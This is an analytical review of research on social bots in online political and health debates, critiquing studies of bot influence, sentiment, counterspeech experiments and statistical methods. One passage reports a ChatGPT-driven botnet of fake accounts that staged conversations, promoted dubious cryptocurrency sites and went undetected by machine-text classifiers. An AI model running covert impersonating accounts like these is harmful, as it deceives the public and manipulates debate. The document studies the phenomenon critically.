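Stella and colleagues warned in their preprint that bots could help violence spread from online platforms to the real world. They left this warning out of the journal version, but still concluded that the bots exacerbated social conflict online. The journal abstract describes the bots as "bombarding Independentists with violent contents", which sounds like abuse sent to individuals.

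About three quarters of the bots' interactions with people were reposts of what those people had written. When a bot reposts an independence supporter's tweet about police violence, the bot's followers can read the tweet and its writer learns that someone has shared it, but the bot hasn't sent the writer anything violent.

The tone of bots' messages to people also followed the tone of messages between people. Messages between people were positive on average until 30 September. Their sentiment fell sharply from midnight, reached its lowest point around midday on the day of the vote, and then moved back towards neutral. Sentiment in bots' messages to people also fell, but messages between bots showed no such drop. On average, both people and bots in the pro-independence group sent negative messages to people, while those in the other group sent positive ones. Stella and colleagues interpret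 this as bots promoting content that humans had written. Their coders found that the bots mainly passed on news headlines from prominent accounts. The obvious cause of the fall in sentiment is the police violence, which would have upset people with or without bots.

Bots could still have increased the amount of negative material that people saw. For example, if a feed has 100 posts, 60 of them negative, and bots add 25 reposts in the same proportions, 75 of the 125 posts are now negative. The proportion is still 60%, so a reader who always stops after 100 posts sees about as many negative posts as before, but one who reads everything sees 15 more.

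The hashtags are better evidence that bots added something of their own. Supporters of independence used "freedom" and "independence" with words such as "fight", "shame" and "dictatorship", and the article attributes these negative associations exclusively to bots. But a figure caption in the same article attributes only the hashtags around #sonunesbesties ("they are beasts") to bots alone, and the others to both humans and bots. So bots probably introduced some hostile language, but people also supplied plenty of their own.

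People in the independence group directed almost 100 times as many interactions at bots as people in the other group, which suggests that the bots had an audience there. But the study classified accounts only as bots or humans, so an automated news feed could count as a bot, and people may have reposted it just for its news.

The study therefore supports the claim in its published title that bots increased exposure to negative content, at least for people who read the extra posts. It doesn't show that anyone became angrier, because it has no comparison between what people wrote or felt after seeing the bots' posts and what they would have written or felt without them.

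### Bots, verified accounts and ordinary people

A few years later, one of the three researchers co-wrote *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (González-Bailón and De Domenico, 2021), comparing the referendum with the Yellow Vests protests, which began in France in late 2018. The paper separates unverified bots from accounts that behaved like bots but that Twitter had verified, such as those of news organisations, journalists and public figures. These verified accounts made up less than 1% of accounts in each debate, yet other users reposted them far more than they reposted unverified bots.

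The bots reposted others more than expected by chance, but this brought them little attention. They were only slightly more central than ordinary human accounts. Few pairs of accounts reposted or mentioned each other, and most of those pairs were two humans. If the bots were trying to draw people into exchanges, they mostly failed. Negative tweets spread slightly further than others.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that people were 1.8 times more central than bots, probably because the two studies averaged over different people. The 2018 study counted only strong ties, which limited it to active, well-connected accounts, while the later, larger network included many people whom hardly anyone reposted. An ordinary person there got slightly less attention than a bot, and both got much less than a verified journalist.

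González-Bailón and De Domenico also warn that their data can't show whether the bots changed anyone's opinions. Bots and humans formed communities that exchanged information, so some people may have seen a lot of bot content even though bots weren't prominent overall. *Bots don't Vote, but They Surely Bother!* (2022) found something similar in the debate over Chile's constitutional referendum. Under strict criteria there were few bots, and they posted much the same content as everyone else, but some communities in the network consisted largely of bots.

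Bots may not always stay at the edge of the conversation. In the debate over Iran's 2021 presidential election, *The footprint of campaign strategies in Farsi Twitter* found that the most reposted 1% of accounts in the two rival camps had average automation scores of 0.81 and 0.78. These central accounts looked like bots, although a busy campaign office may look automated too.

The number of bots in a debate is a poor guide to their influence. *Detecting Bots and Assessing Their Impact in Social Networks* (2018) used a mathematical model of how opinions spread to estimate how far bots shifted them. In the Brexit network, 5.6% of accounts were bots, and they posted more often than people, but their estimated effect on opinion was not significant. In the Yellow Vests network, bots on the protesters' side had a strong estimated effect, apparently because they posted more often than the bots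 on the other side. Nobody checked these estimates against what people came to believe.

Even the share of bots is uncertain. The same model put bots at just over 12% of the Yellow Vests network, while González-Bailón and De Domenico classified about 40% of accounts in their Yellow Vests data as unverified bots. The two studies collected different data, but a gap this large must partly reflect how they defined and detected bots. The share of bots also depends on the activity. *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) found that only 2.8% of the accounts that shared links to videos were bots, and only 0.26% were verified, so ordinary people did nearly all the sharing.

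### Anger in pandemic debates

Some studies of the pandemic scored anger separately from other negative emotions. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies*, collected 195,201 tweets with the hashtag #coronavirus from three dates in early 2020. They used a Botometer cut-off of 0.5 to identify suspected bots and standard software to count emotional words. About 9% of the accounts were suspected bots, and they wrote about 9.5% of the tweets, so they were hardly more active than people.

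The researchers then tracked 416,204 reposts of these tweets on the four topics where sentiment was negative overall, to see whose angry words other accounts passed on. The table gives shares of all the anger in reposts on each topic. Reposts between two humans or between two bots account for the rest.

| Topic | People reposted bots | Bots reposted people |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the US | 12% | 10% |
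| Economic impacts | 6% | 10% |
| COVID-19 in China | 3% | 12% |
| Health risks | 0% | 5% |

On three topics, bots spread people's anger more than people spread bots' anger. The reverse was true for COVID-19 in the US, where the debate was largely about Donald Trump. Shi and colleagues conclude that bots "managed to trigger" the transmission of anger from bots to people on this topic. But the two-point difference could come from a few widely shared tweets, and a person who reposts an angry message may have been angry already or may simply agree with it. On the same topic, 74% of the anger passed from one human to another.

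Tweets about the US from suspected bots were slightly angrier on average than those from people, scoring 2.30 compared with 2.12. Part of this difference may arise because Botometer uses sentiment to help identify bots.

*When negativity is the fuel* examined 1.2 million tweets about the Spanish government's handling of the pandemic. It classified 15% of the accounts as bots, and they wrote 14% of the messages. It concludes that bots made the debate more extreme on key issues and increased its negativity, but the differences it reports are very small. On a polarisation scale from 0 to 1, bots scored 0.765 and other accounts 0.761. The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated 1,500 repeated samples from the same data as separate observations, which can make a trivial difference significant. On politics, the index of negative words was 0.687 for bots and 0.672 for other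 accounts. The highest score on that index was 0.704, for messages about the economy from accounts that weren't bots.

Politics was the main topic of 48% of the bots' messages, compared with 21% of other accounts' messages. A bot can make a debate more quarrelsome by steering it towards a divisive subject, even if it is no ruder than the people already there. But the Spanish data don't show whether the bots' messages led people to talk more about politics.

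Bots may also carry messages between people who would not otherwise see them. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* examined Covid tweets from a week in May 2021 when the Wuhan lab-leak theory was attracting a lot of attention. Of the 30 most reposted accounts, 22 were verified. Of the 30 accounts that did the most to link otherwise separate parts of the network, Botometer could score 29, and 19 of those were suspected bots. The study infers that bots had more indirect influence than humans. But it used only 1% of the tweets, so most of the real connections were missing, and an account that looked like an important bridge may have been one of many in the full network.

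Outside the pandemic, bots have sometimes used milder language than people. *Bots, disinformation, and the first impeachment of U.S. President Donald Trump* found that a small number of bots produced a disproportionate amount of content, but that their language was generally less toxic than that of humans. The bots' estimated impact was highest on politically charged days. The events themselves would have drawn more attention to everyone's posts on those days, so this finding doesn't show that bots made the debate more heated.

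### Networks run by language models

In most of these debates, bots relied heavily on text that people had written. A language model can write a new message for every post, so bots that use one no longer need text written by people. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, published by Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media in August 2023, Yang and Menczer describe an early case. They found more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to write posts. The accounts combined these posts with stolen images, and replied to and reposted one another. They promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites and spread harmful comments.

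Older astroturf campaigns could often be detected because their accounts posted nearly identical comments. In this network, the best available classifiers for machine-written text couldn't tell the accounts' posts from those of humans, but the accounts could still be identified as a group by their coordination. A person who meets only one such account in an argument doesn't see that coordination.

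The case shows that software can stage a conversation between invented people. But most of the replies in it went from one fake account to another, so it is poor evidence about how such accounts argue with real people. Staged conversations could still affect bystanders, because fake condemnation may make people as punitive as real condemnation does, but the botnet study didn't test this.

The models behind those accounts are now more than three years old, and newer ones are far more capable. The improvement probably matters most for replies, which made up only about 1% of bots' contact with people in the Catalan debate. If operators use language-model agents mainly to argue, studies that map only reposts will miss most of those arguments.

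## What an exchange with a bot does to a person's later posts

To find out whether a bot's message changed anyone, researchers have to compare what the same people wrote before and after it. Repost counts only show who may have seen the message. The change could occur within the exchange, if a person replies angrily to an angry bot, or last into the following weeks (carry-over).

### Emotions in direct exchanges

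*Why so Emotional?* (Kušen and Strembeck, 2018) compared the emotions expressed by bots and people in 4.4 million English tweets that 1.3 million accounts posted in late 2016. The tweets concerned 24 events, of which ten were positive (such as Thanksgiving), ten negative (such as the bombing of Aleppo) and four polarizing (such as the American presidential election). The researchers identified bots with DeBot, a program that looks for accounts whose activity is suspiciously synchronised. It flagged 35,247 accounts, or 2.7%. DeBot would probably miss a bot that works alone, as @arguetron did.

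Software scored each tweet for anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, trust, anticipation and surprise. People's emotions mostly matched the mood of the event, and bots' emotions matched it much less. During positive events, people's positive emotions outscored their negative ones by 0.666, compared with 0.282 for bots. During negative events, people's negative emotions outscored their positive ones by 0.192, while bots' scores for the two were almost equal. During polarizing events, bots were more positive than people.

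However, the software can score a hostile post as positive. When one bot wrote that it would be "so happy" to see Barack Obama leave the White House, the software counted this as joy. Some bots also attached the hashtag #thanksgiving to attacks on politicians, so part of the mismatch came from bots writing about politics rather than the holiday.

In *Something draws near, I can feel it*, Kušen and Strembeck (2019) studied direct messages, by which they meant public tweets that mention another user. These made up only 6 to 9% of the tweets. In the polarizing events, 1,628 bots sent about 4,000 of the 119,000 direct messages.

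During polarizing events, bots' direct messages scored significantly higher than people's for anger, fear and sadness. During negative events, they scored significantly lower for seven of the eight emotions. These results don't support the abstract's description of bots as "indistinguishable from humans" in the emotions of these messages. Bots' direct messages during negative events were still mostly negative, like everyone else's. The differences are averages over thousands of messages, so a person who received one message could hardly have told from its emotion whether a bot had sent it.

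Kušen and Strembeck then looked for patterns in who wrote to whom. They took every group of three connected accounts and recorded which of them sent emotional messages to which. They call a pattern an emotion-exchange motif if it occurs significantly more often than in 1,000 random networks where each account sends and receives as many messages as it really did. The main motifs were simple:

- One account writes to two others.
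- Two accounts write to the same third account.
- One account writes to a second, which writes to a third.
- Two accounts write to each other, and a third either writes to one of them or receives a message from one.

During the polarizing events, the bots in these motifs mostly received messages. On average, a bot received 4.15 messages with negative emotions and sent 0.56. This fits the case of @arguetron, whose opponents did much to keep the argument going. In some groups, all three accounts were connected to one another, but during polarizing events these groups consisted only of people.

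The researchers suggest that bots use emotional content to provoke emotional reactions. In one example, a bot invited people to follow a live stream from Aleppo, and more than a day later someone answered that children were being bombed with chlorine. The person was obviously upset about the bombing and would have been upset without the bot. The motifs also don't record the order of the messages, so they can't show whether the bot's anger came before the person's.

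The same researchers got different results for riots. *Investigation of Emotion Exchange Motifs in Bot/Human Interactions During Riot Events* reports that up to 87% of the bots wrote directly to people, compared with at most 9% in the data from 2016. But *On Message Exchange Motifs Emerging During Human/Bot Interactions in Multilayer Networks*, which covers riots in Hamburg and Philadelphia, reports that exchanges with bots were sporadic and followed no significant pattern. *You talkin' to me?* (2020) reports that patterns appeared once the researchers took the emotions of the messages into account. How often bots address people evidently depends a lot on the event.

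### Chats with a bot in a fixed mood

An experiment can settle the order of events because the researchers choose the bot's emotional tone in advance. *The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which 91 people each chatted with three versions of a bot for seven minutes, and the researchers varied the order. The positive version was polite and supportive, the negative one was confrontational and stressed its differences with the user, and the neutral one ignored emotion. Everyone knew they were talking to a machine.

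People's emotions shifted in the same direction as the bot's tone. After each chat, people rated how much positive or negative change they had noticed in themselves, and these ratings differed more between the three versions of the bot than any other ratings did. People also used more anger-related words and fewer positive words with the negative bot than with the positive one, and they agreed with it less.

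But Tadić and colleagues conclude that people were rather passive towards the negative bot and made no attempt to retaliate. The software also rated their words as less excited and less dominant with that bot. They wrote as much to it as to the other versions and answered just as quickly. The stranger who argued with MGonz behaved very differently, perhaps because he thought a person was insulting him.

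The results probably overstate how much the bot changed people's feelings. Participants saw the rating statements before the first chat, including the two about emotional change, so they could guess what the experiment was about. The text scores came from a list of about a thousand words, and someone who answers a bot's unpleasant remark often has to use unpleasant words, whatever they feel. The experiment also ended with the last chat, so it can't show whether anyone was still in a worse mood the next day.

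### Thirty days before and after a reply

Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024), in *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, studied whether contact with a bot affected people's later posts in a real public debate. They collected 201,010 tweets about Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest movement, from 18 November to 10 December 2019. They then examined tweets about the protests by people who had replied to or quoted a bot, covering the 30 days before and 30 days after the first such contact.

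The final sample had 303 of these people and 184 matched users who had taken part in the same debate without directly engaging with a bot. The researchers matched the two groups on profile figures such as the number of posts, followers and likes, and how fast these were growing, but not on the tone of their earlier tweets.

An account counted as a bot only if it had a high Botometer score and at least one of the researchers' own classifiers also labelled it a bot. This test is stricter than a bot score alone, but it still labelled nearly half of all accounts as bots. Bot scores are known to contain errors, so some of the 303 had probably replied to a person.

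The analysis uses a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much each group changed and subtracts one change from the other:

Y_it = α + β₁Treat_i + β₂Post_t + β₃(Treat_i × Post_t) + ε_it

Y_it is the average sentiment of person i's tweets on day t. Treat_i is 1 for people who replied to a bot and 0 for matched users, and Post_t is 1 for days after the reply and 0 for days before it. α is the matched users' average sentiment before the reply, β₁ is the initial gap between the groups, and β₂ is the matched users' change after the reply. β₃, the coefficient of interest, is the extra change among people who replied. ε_it is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

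Suppose the people who replied to a bot averaged 0.10 before and 0.02 after, while the matched users went from 0.05 to 0.03. (These numbers are invented.) The first group fell by 0.08 and the second by 0.02, so:

β₃ = (0.02 − 0.10) − (0.03 − 0.05) = −0.06

If bad news made everybody gloomier by 0.02, the subtraction removes that change. But β₃ would also be −0.06 if the people who replied stayed at 0.10 and the matched users rose from 0.05 to 0.11. In both cases, attributing the −0.06 to the bot requires assuming that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the bot.

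Li and colleagues checked whether the groups had been on similar trends before the reply. The trends in the number of tweets were very close (p = 0.967). The difference in sentiment trends narrowly missed significance (p = 0.076), which is weak support for the assumption that they were similar.

### Did their tweets become more negative?

Li and colleagues conclude that contact with a bot consistently made later tweets more negative among people who supported the protests and among neutral people, but not among opponents. The effect was largest for neutral people.

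The supplement to the preprint *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* gives the coefficients, from which we can calculate each group's averages. The averages in the table come from the models without control variables, at the main bot-score cut-off of 0.65.

| Group | Replied to a bot: before → after | Matched users: before → after | β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.022 → −0.039 | −0.121 → −0.026 | −0.112 |
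| Supporters | 0.006 → −0.022 | −0.142 → −0.060 | −0.110 |
| Neutral | −0.044 → −0.013 | −0.041 → 0.226 | −0.236 |
| Opponents | −0.058 → −0.085 | −0.108 → −0.162 | 0.027 |

The people who replied to a bot hardly changed. On a scale from −1 to 1, their average score fell by 0.017, while that of the matched users, who never replied to a bot, rose by 0.095. About 85% of the estimated effect therefore comes from the matched users. Neutral people who replied to a bot became slightly more positive, and the estimated harm was greatest for this group because their matched users improved far more. Supporters and opponents who replied to a bot fell by almost the same amount (0.028 and 0.027), so the apparent effect on only one side comes from the difference between their matched users.

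Contact with bots may still have had a real effect, if the mood of the whole debate improved and the contact stopped some people from cheering up with everyone else. But the matched users may have started out unusually negative by chance and then returned to normal. The overall figures fit this second explanation well, since the two groups began almost 0.1 apart and ended nearly level. Matching people on the tone of their earlier tweets would have made the two explanations easier to tell apart.

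The difference between supporters and opponents is fragile too. When Li and colleagues raised the cut-off to 0.75, the effect on supporters was no longer significant, while the effect on opponents became so (−0.114). The result for neutral people held, but it rests on few of them. At the main cut-off, the model for this group has 3,240 daily observations, which is only 54 people if each contributed 60 days.

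Days on which people tweeted nothing may also distort the sentiment results. The preprint lists 17,598 observations both for its models of how much people tweeted, which include those days, and for its main model of sentiment, even though a day without tweets has no sentiment to measure. If the researchers entered such days as 0, someone who began to post mildly negative tweets more often would get a lower average without becoming any more negative.

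Even a clear fall in sentiment wouldn't necessarily mean anger, because the researchers used VADER, which scores how positive or negative a text is using a word list and fixed rules.

### How much they tweeted, and what they thought

People tweeted more about the protests after contact with an astroturf bot and less after contact with other kinds, such as spam accounts. Li and colleagues suggest that political bots provoke people into the debate and other bots put them off. They estimate that about two encounters with bots produce one extra tweet.

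In the preprint's model with control variables, the increase after contact with astroturf bots was about 58%, relative to the change among matched users. It was significant when the cut-off for separating bots from people was 0.65 or 0.70, but not at 0.75. The decrease after contact with other bots was significant only at 0.70. The increase is therefore better supported, though both results depend on the cut-off.

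The astroturf label is also uncertain, because it means only that Botometer rated an account as similar to known political bots, and a very active human campaigner might look similar too. People also often reply to a campaigner just as they are getting interested in an issue, when they would soon have tweeted more anyway.

Contact with bots didn't change people's positions on the protests, though they may have sounded a little gloomier afterwards. The researchers asked ChatGPT to rate each person's support from their tweets before and after the contact, and its ratings correlated well with those of human coders. Among people who had replied to a bot, 9% moved towards neutrality and 7% switched sides, compared with 10% and 6% of matched users.

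It isn't clear how long any change in tone lasted. The model compares the averages for the 30 days before and after the contact, so a bad mood that lasted three days could look the same as a milder one that lasted a month. Li and colleagues write that the effects appear to be short-lived. They also argue that these small effects add up to a profound influence on public debate because there are so many bots. That doesn't follow from their results, because if a bad mood fades within days, its effects may never accumulate, and someone who has answered ten bots may be no gloomier than someone who has answered one.

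### Who led whom when the debate flared up

The same article also examines whether bots or people acted first in four sudden bursts of activity, each on a different topic. The researchers tested whether bots' tweets helped to predict people's tweets about half an hour later, and the reverse. They used a vector error correction model, which allows for two series that tend to move together in the long run. The model also accounts for how often users reposted major news outlets, since news could prompt both bots and people to tweet.

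| Burst | Number of tweets: who predicted whom | Sentiment: who predicted whom |
|---|---|---|
| Protest at a football game | Neither | Neither |
| Disruptive protests | Bots predicted people | People predicted bots |
| Messages against the protests | Each predicted the other, bots more strongly | People predicted bots |
| Politicised activism | Each predicted the other | Each predicted the other |

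The abstract states that bots influenced people more than people influenced bots. The table supports this for the number of tweets in two of the four bursts, but it shows the opposite for sentiment. People's sentiment predicted the bots' sentiment in three bursts, and the bots' sentiment predicted people's in only one of those three. The body of the article does state that humans drove the sentiment.

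Even that is uncertain, because Li and colleagues reached the opposite result in the preprint. They analysed the same four bursts with a simpler method, Granger causality tests, and found that the bots' sentiment predicted people's in three of them, while people's sentiment predicted the bots' in only one. Since the result depends on the choice of statistical model, the data probably can't settle the direction of influence.

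The bursts were also very short. The one about disruptive protests lasted two hours at most, which gives no more than 24 five-minute intervals to analyse. Over 86% of its tweets were people's reposts of accounts that the researchers had classified as bots. A few popular posts could produce that share, and if some of them came from misclassified human accounts, the burst would provide little evidence about bots.

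### Was it the bot or the argument?

The biggest problem with the 30-day comparison is that nobody checked whether the matched users, who had not replied to a bot, had replied to anyone else. The two groups may therefore differ in whether they had been arguing at all, and arguing with a stranger could put people in a bad mood whether the stranger is a bot or a person.

The argument may also have started before the bot joined it. Suppose Marta, the shopkeeper, spends a morning quarrelling with three neighbours about the street closure and then answers a bot. Her tweets are gloomier that week than the week before, while those of a matched shopkeeper who stayed out of the quarrel show no change. The method attributes the whole difference to the bot, even though the neighbours may have affected her more. Li and colleagues adjusted for the topic, the popularity of the bot's tweet and how often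 each person had dealt with bots, but not for whether someone was already quarrelling with other people.

A third group would help, made up of people who replied to a human stranger in the same debate, at about the same time, after a message of similar content and tone. The researchers would also need to match all three groups on the tone of their earlier tweets. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sentiment then fell by 0.10 among people who had replied to a bot and by 0.08 among those who had replied to a person, but rose by 0.01 among those who had replied to nobody. The original comparison, with people who had replied to nobody, would put the bot's effect at −0.11, while a comparison with people who had replied to a human would put it at only −0.02.

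This comparison needs accurate labels. If many of the supposed bots are people, the first two groups will look alike even if bots have a distinct effect. Researchers would have to check the accounts by hand, which is manageable for a few hundred replies.

Researchers could plot each person's sentiment day by day to see whether it fell before or after the quarrel. If someone's tweets became gloomier two days before they answered the bot, the bot didn't start the decline. A decline that began on the same day would still be ambiguous, because people choose when to reply, and they may be most likely to answer a provocation when something else has already annoyed them. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly choosing which people the bot contradicts.

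## Experiments in which researchers' bots contradict or rebuke real users

Experiments in which researchers chose at random whom their bots contacted have produced apparently opposite results. In one, polite corrections led Twitter users to share slightly nastier posts. In another, a rebuke led some users to post fewer racist slurs.

### Correcting false political news

In *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) used bots to correct 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. According to MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?*, each user had tweeted one of 11 articles debunked by the fact-checking site Snopes, such as a story that Donald Trump once evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The bot accounts were at least three months old, had at least 1,000 followers each and looked like real people.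 All appeared to be white men with varied politics, according to Skepchick's *New Study*. They replied publicly, hesitantly suggesting that the article might not be true and linking to the Snopes page.

According to *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), 1cademy's study notes on the paper, the bots sent about 114 replies a day for two weeks in early 2020, until Twitter suspended them. They sent 1,586 corrections in total, of which 1,454 arrived. The experiment used a stepped-wedge design, in which everyone is due to receive the message but on different days, usually in random order. If Marta, the shopkeeper, gets her correction on Monday and another user gets his on Thursday, his posts on Monday and Tuesday show roughly what hers would have looked like without it.

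In the 24 hours after a correction, the news sources that people retweeted were about 1% less accurate. Their retweets were also over 1% more partisan and contained language that was about 3% more toxic. These changes are small. For example, a 3% rise would take an average toxicity score from 0.200 to 0.206.

The correction led people to retweet slightly ruder posts, but the tweets they wrote themselves didn't change significantly. David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks this is because people take some care over their own tweets but retweet quickly, and a public correction may shift their attention from accuracy to social worries such as embarrassment. The results fit this explanation, but a record of retweets can't show whether anyone was embarrassed. People may also have been annoyed that a stranger was correcting something they had posted about 81 days earlier.

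A much larger study, co-written by Mosleh, later followed corrected users for longer. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) examined Community Notes, the corrections that X displays under a post when contributors who usually disagree rate them as helpful. They compared 29,049 posts that received a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose proposed notes X never displayed, and tracked the people who posted them for four weeks before and after.

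After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval: −2.7% to 2.6%), and the number of misleading posts didn't change significantly either. But the quarter of accounts with the most misleading earlier posts then posted 10.2% more, and there was weaker evidence that they also posted more misleading content. X doesn't assign notes at random, so this is less secure evidence of causation than an experiment would provide.

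Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, not reposts. Their result agrees with the 2021 experiment, which found no effect on original posts. Nobody has yet checked, on the scale of their study, whether corrections make people's reposts worse.

### A month of posts from the other side

A bot can also contradict people without writing to them. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), 1,652 American Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week answered a survey about their politics. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 each to follow a bot for a month, without telling them what it would post. The bot retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the opposing side. Participants could earn up to $18 more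 by answering weekly questions about its posts.

The researchers measured political opinions on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who didn't. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change. Since the scale combines ten questions, a shift of 0.12 is about the same as each Republican moving one step on one question.

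Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60, for Republicans who answered every weekly question correctly, and report that the effect increased with compliance. Most of that increase is arithmetic. The calculation assumes that the offer changed only those who complied, so a stricter definition of compliance divides the same total shift among fewer people:

- The 316 Republicans who received the offer shifted by 0.12 each, or about 38 points in total.
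- If only the 181 who followed the bot throughout changed, each shifted by 38 / 181 = 0.21.
- If only the 53 who answered everything correctly changed, each shifted by 38 / 53 = 0.72.

The published figures for the last two groups are 0.19 and 0.60, slightly lower because they come from models with control variables. These figures don't show that Republicans who read more of the bot's posts moved further to the right.

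The 0.12 comes from a randomised comparison, but its cause is unclear. Bail and colleagues note that Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to the prominent people whose posts the bot shared, rather than to opposing views. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether the month of retweets made anyone angry.

### Rebuking people for slurs and insults

For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Munger searched Twitter in August and September 2015 for users who had aimed a racist slur against black people at another account. Munger selected 242 white men and anonymous users who regularly used offensive language, excluding people who seemed to be joking with friends. Within a day of the slur, a bot replied to everyone outside the control group with a reminder that such language hurts real people.

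The bots had cartoon portraits with the same face and professional clothes. Munger varied their skin colour and names so that they appeared to be either white or black men, and gave each one either at most ten followers or between 500 and 550.

Only the white bots with many followers had a significant effect. Compared with the control group, the people they rebuked used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day over the first week, 0.16 fewer over the first two weeks and 0.11 fewer over the first month. At two months, the effect was no longer significant. These averages imply about 1.8 fewer uses per person in the first week and 3.3 over the month, so more than half of the reduction came in the first week.

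Munger concludes that a rebuke works best when it comes from a high-status member of the person's own group. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because each experimental group had only about 50 people and the main analysis compares each type of bot with the control group rather than with the other types. The other three types also reduced use of the slur, though not significantly, so chance could explain why the high-status in-group bots seemed to do better.

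The reduction appeared only among the 158 people whose profiles showed neither a real name nor a photo of themselves, although Munger had predicted that anonymous users would respond less. Among the other 84, no type of bot reduced use of the slur, and black bots with few followers increased it by 0.28 uses a day in the first week. But those 84 people were split among five groups of about 17, so one or two furious users could account for much of that increase.

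About 30% of the people replied to the bot, some of them with more slurs. Munger suggests that this reaction partly hid the rebuke's benefit in the first week, though he proposed this only after seeing the results. If he is right, a rebuke can escalate an exchange and still reduce abuse afterwards.

For *Artificial intelligence against hate* (2021), Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues ran a bot on two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for about six months. Whenever its software detected a personal attack, the bot waited three to six minutes and then replied. The account had a male username and a posting history that the researchers had bought. One of the experimenters also posted from it every day about subjects such as octopuses and jazz albums.

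Each reply began with a friendly introduction and then expressed disapproval of hurtful language, appealed to a general value such as respect, or asked for empathy with the person under attack. The table gives the share of users' comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after.

| Reply | Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 208 | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Appeal to values | 141 | 2.1% | 1.4% |
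| Empathy | 105 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| None | 437 | 1.9% | 2.0% |

All three approaches did better than no reply, and the differences between them weren't significant. A fall from 2.3% to 1.7% is about one fewer attack per 170 comments.

However, this wasn't a randomised experiment, because the control group came from other forums. The bot also replied to people just after they had attacked someone, while the researchers picked a random moment for each member of the control group. People first observed at their angriest often calm down anyway.

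A more serious problem is that Bilewicz and colleagues included only people who commented at least as often after the reply as before it. The analysis therefore left out anyone the bot annoyed so much that they posted less or left Reddit. Four of the seven authors also worked for Samurai Labs, whose software was used to identify attacks. The study's design doesn't justify the confidence of *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content* (2025), which presents the study as showing that automated counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or abusive posts, can effectively reduce toxic language.

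In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups reduces hate*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) report a larger randomised experiment that found more modest benefits. They replied to xenophobic tweets by American users, in an experiment covering 2,102 tweets, including a control group. People wrote the replies under false identities, so the accounts weren't bots, but someone who gets a reply from a covert bot is in much the same position.

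In the control group, which received no reply, 5.1% of users deleted their tweet. The rate was 8.7% among users who received a reply encouraging them to consider a minority's point of view, for example by recalling a time when someone had attacked them online. It was 6.6% among those who received a reply that simply expressed disapproval, which wasn't significantly higher than in the control group. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6% of tweets in the control group and 0.3% among people who received either kind of reply, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

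Two of the researchers read all 418 answers to the replies and judged that 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral and 180 (43%) were hostile, either repeating the xenophobia or attacking the account. The replies still made people more likely to delete their tweets, though someone who looked only at the argument that followed would probably think the counterspeech had failed.

### Counterspeech from language models

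The bots in these experiments used fixed sentences or combined prepared phrases. A language model can write a new reply to each person, which might be more persuasive, but early results are mixed.

In *Taming toxic talk*, an experiment involving 893 people, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities to invite people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with an AI chatbot. Over the following month, the toxic behaviour of those invited didn't differ significantly from that of a control group. A conversation gives a chatbot much more room to persuade someone than a single reply does, so better-worded replies may not be enough to change how people behave. But if many people declined the invitation, the average could hide a real benefit to those who accepted.

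Another approach is to influence the audience. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech* (2023), a language model answered hateful tweets about Ukrainian refugees in a live experiment on Twitter, and the replies reduced other users' engagement with them. Lower engagement might eventually discourage the writers, since people post more outrage when others reward it, but it doesn't show whether the writers calmed down.

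*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) notes that most such systems write their replies mainly from the toxic message itself. This makes them almost as stateless as @arguetron, though they write far better. In the paper's own experiments, the model also received information about the user, the conversation and the community's norms. The main result, stated in the title, is based on people's ratings of the replies, and a reply that readers find persuasive may still enrage the person who receives it.

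Counterspeech can also change what bystanders do. In *Echoes of Norms* (2026), people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent in public discussions read hateful posts, along with replies to them from a language-model bot called Civilbot. The bot encouraged some people to respond themselves, while others left it to respond for them. Poor replies from the bot sometimes discouraged people from joining in and sometimes frustrated them into responding. Such replies could therefore start an argument between people who would otherwise have ignored the original post.

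### Why the results differ

The main experiments differ in so many ways that we can't attribute their results to any single feature.

| Study | What people received | Subject | Main result | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosleh and colleagues | Public correction | Political news | Slightly worse retweets | 24 hours |
| Bail and colleagues | Retweets in their feed | Party politics | Republicans more conservative, no clear change in Democrats | 1 month |
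| Munger | Public rebuke | Racist slurs | Fewer slurs after a rebuke from white bots with many followers | 2 months |
| Bilewicz and colleagues | Public rebuke or appeal | Personal attacks | Fewer attacks, but no random assignment | 60 days |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Public appeal or disapproval | Xenophobia | More deletions after appeals, no clear later change | 4 weeks |

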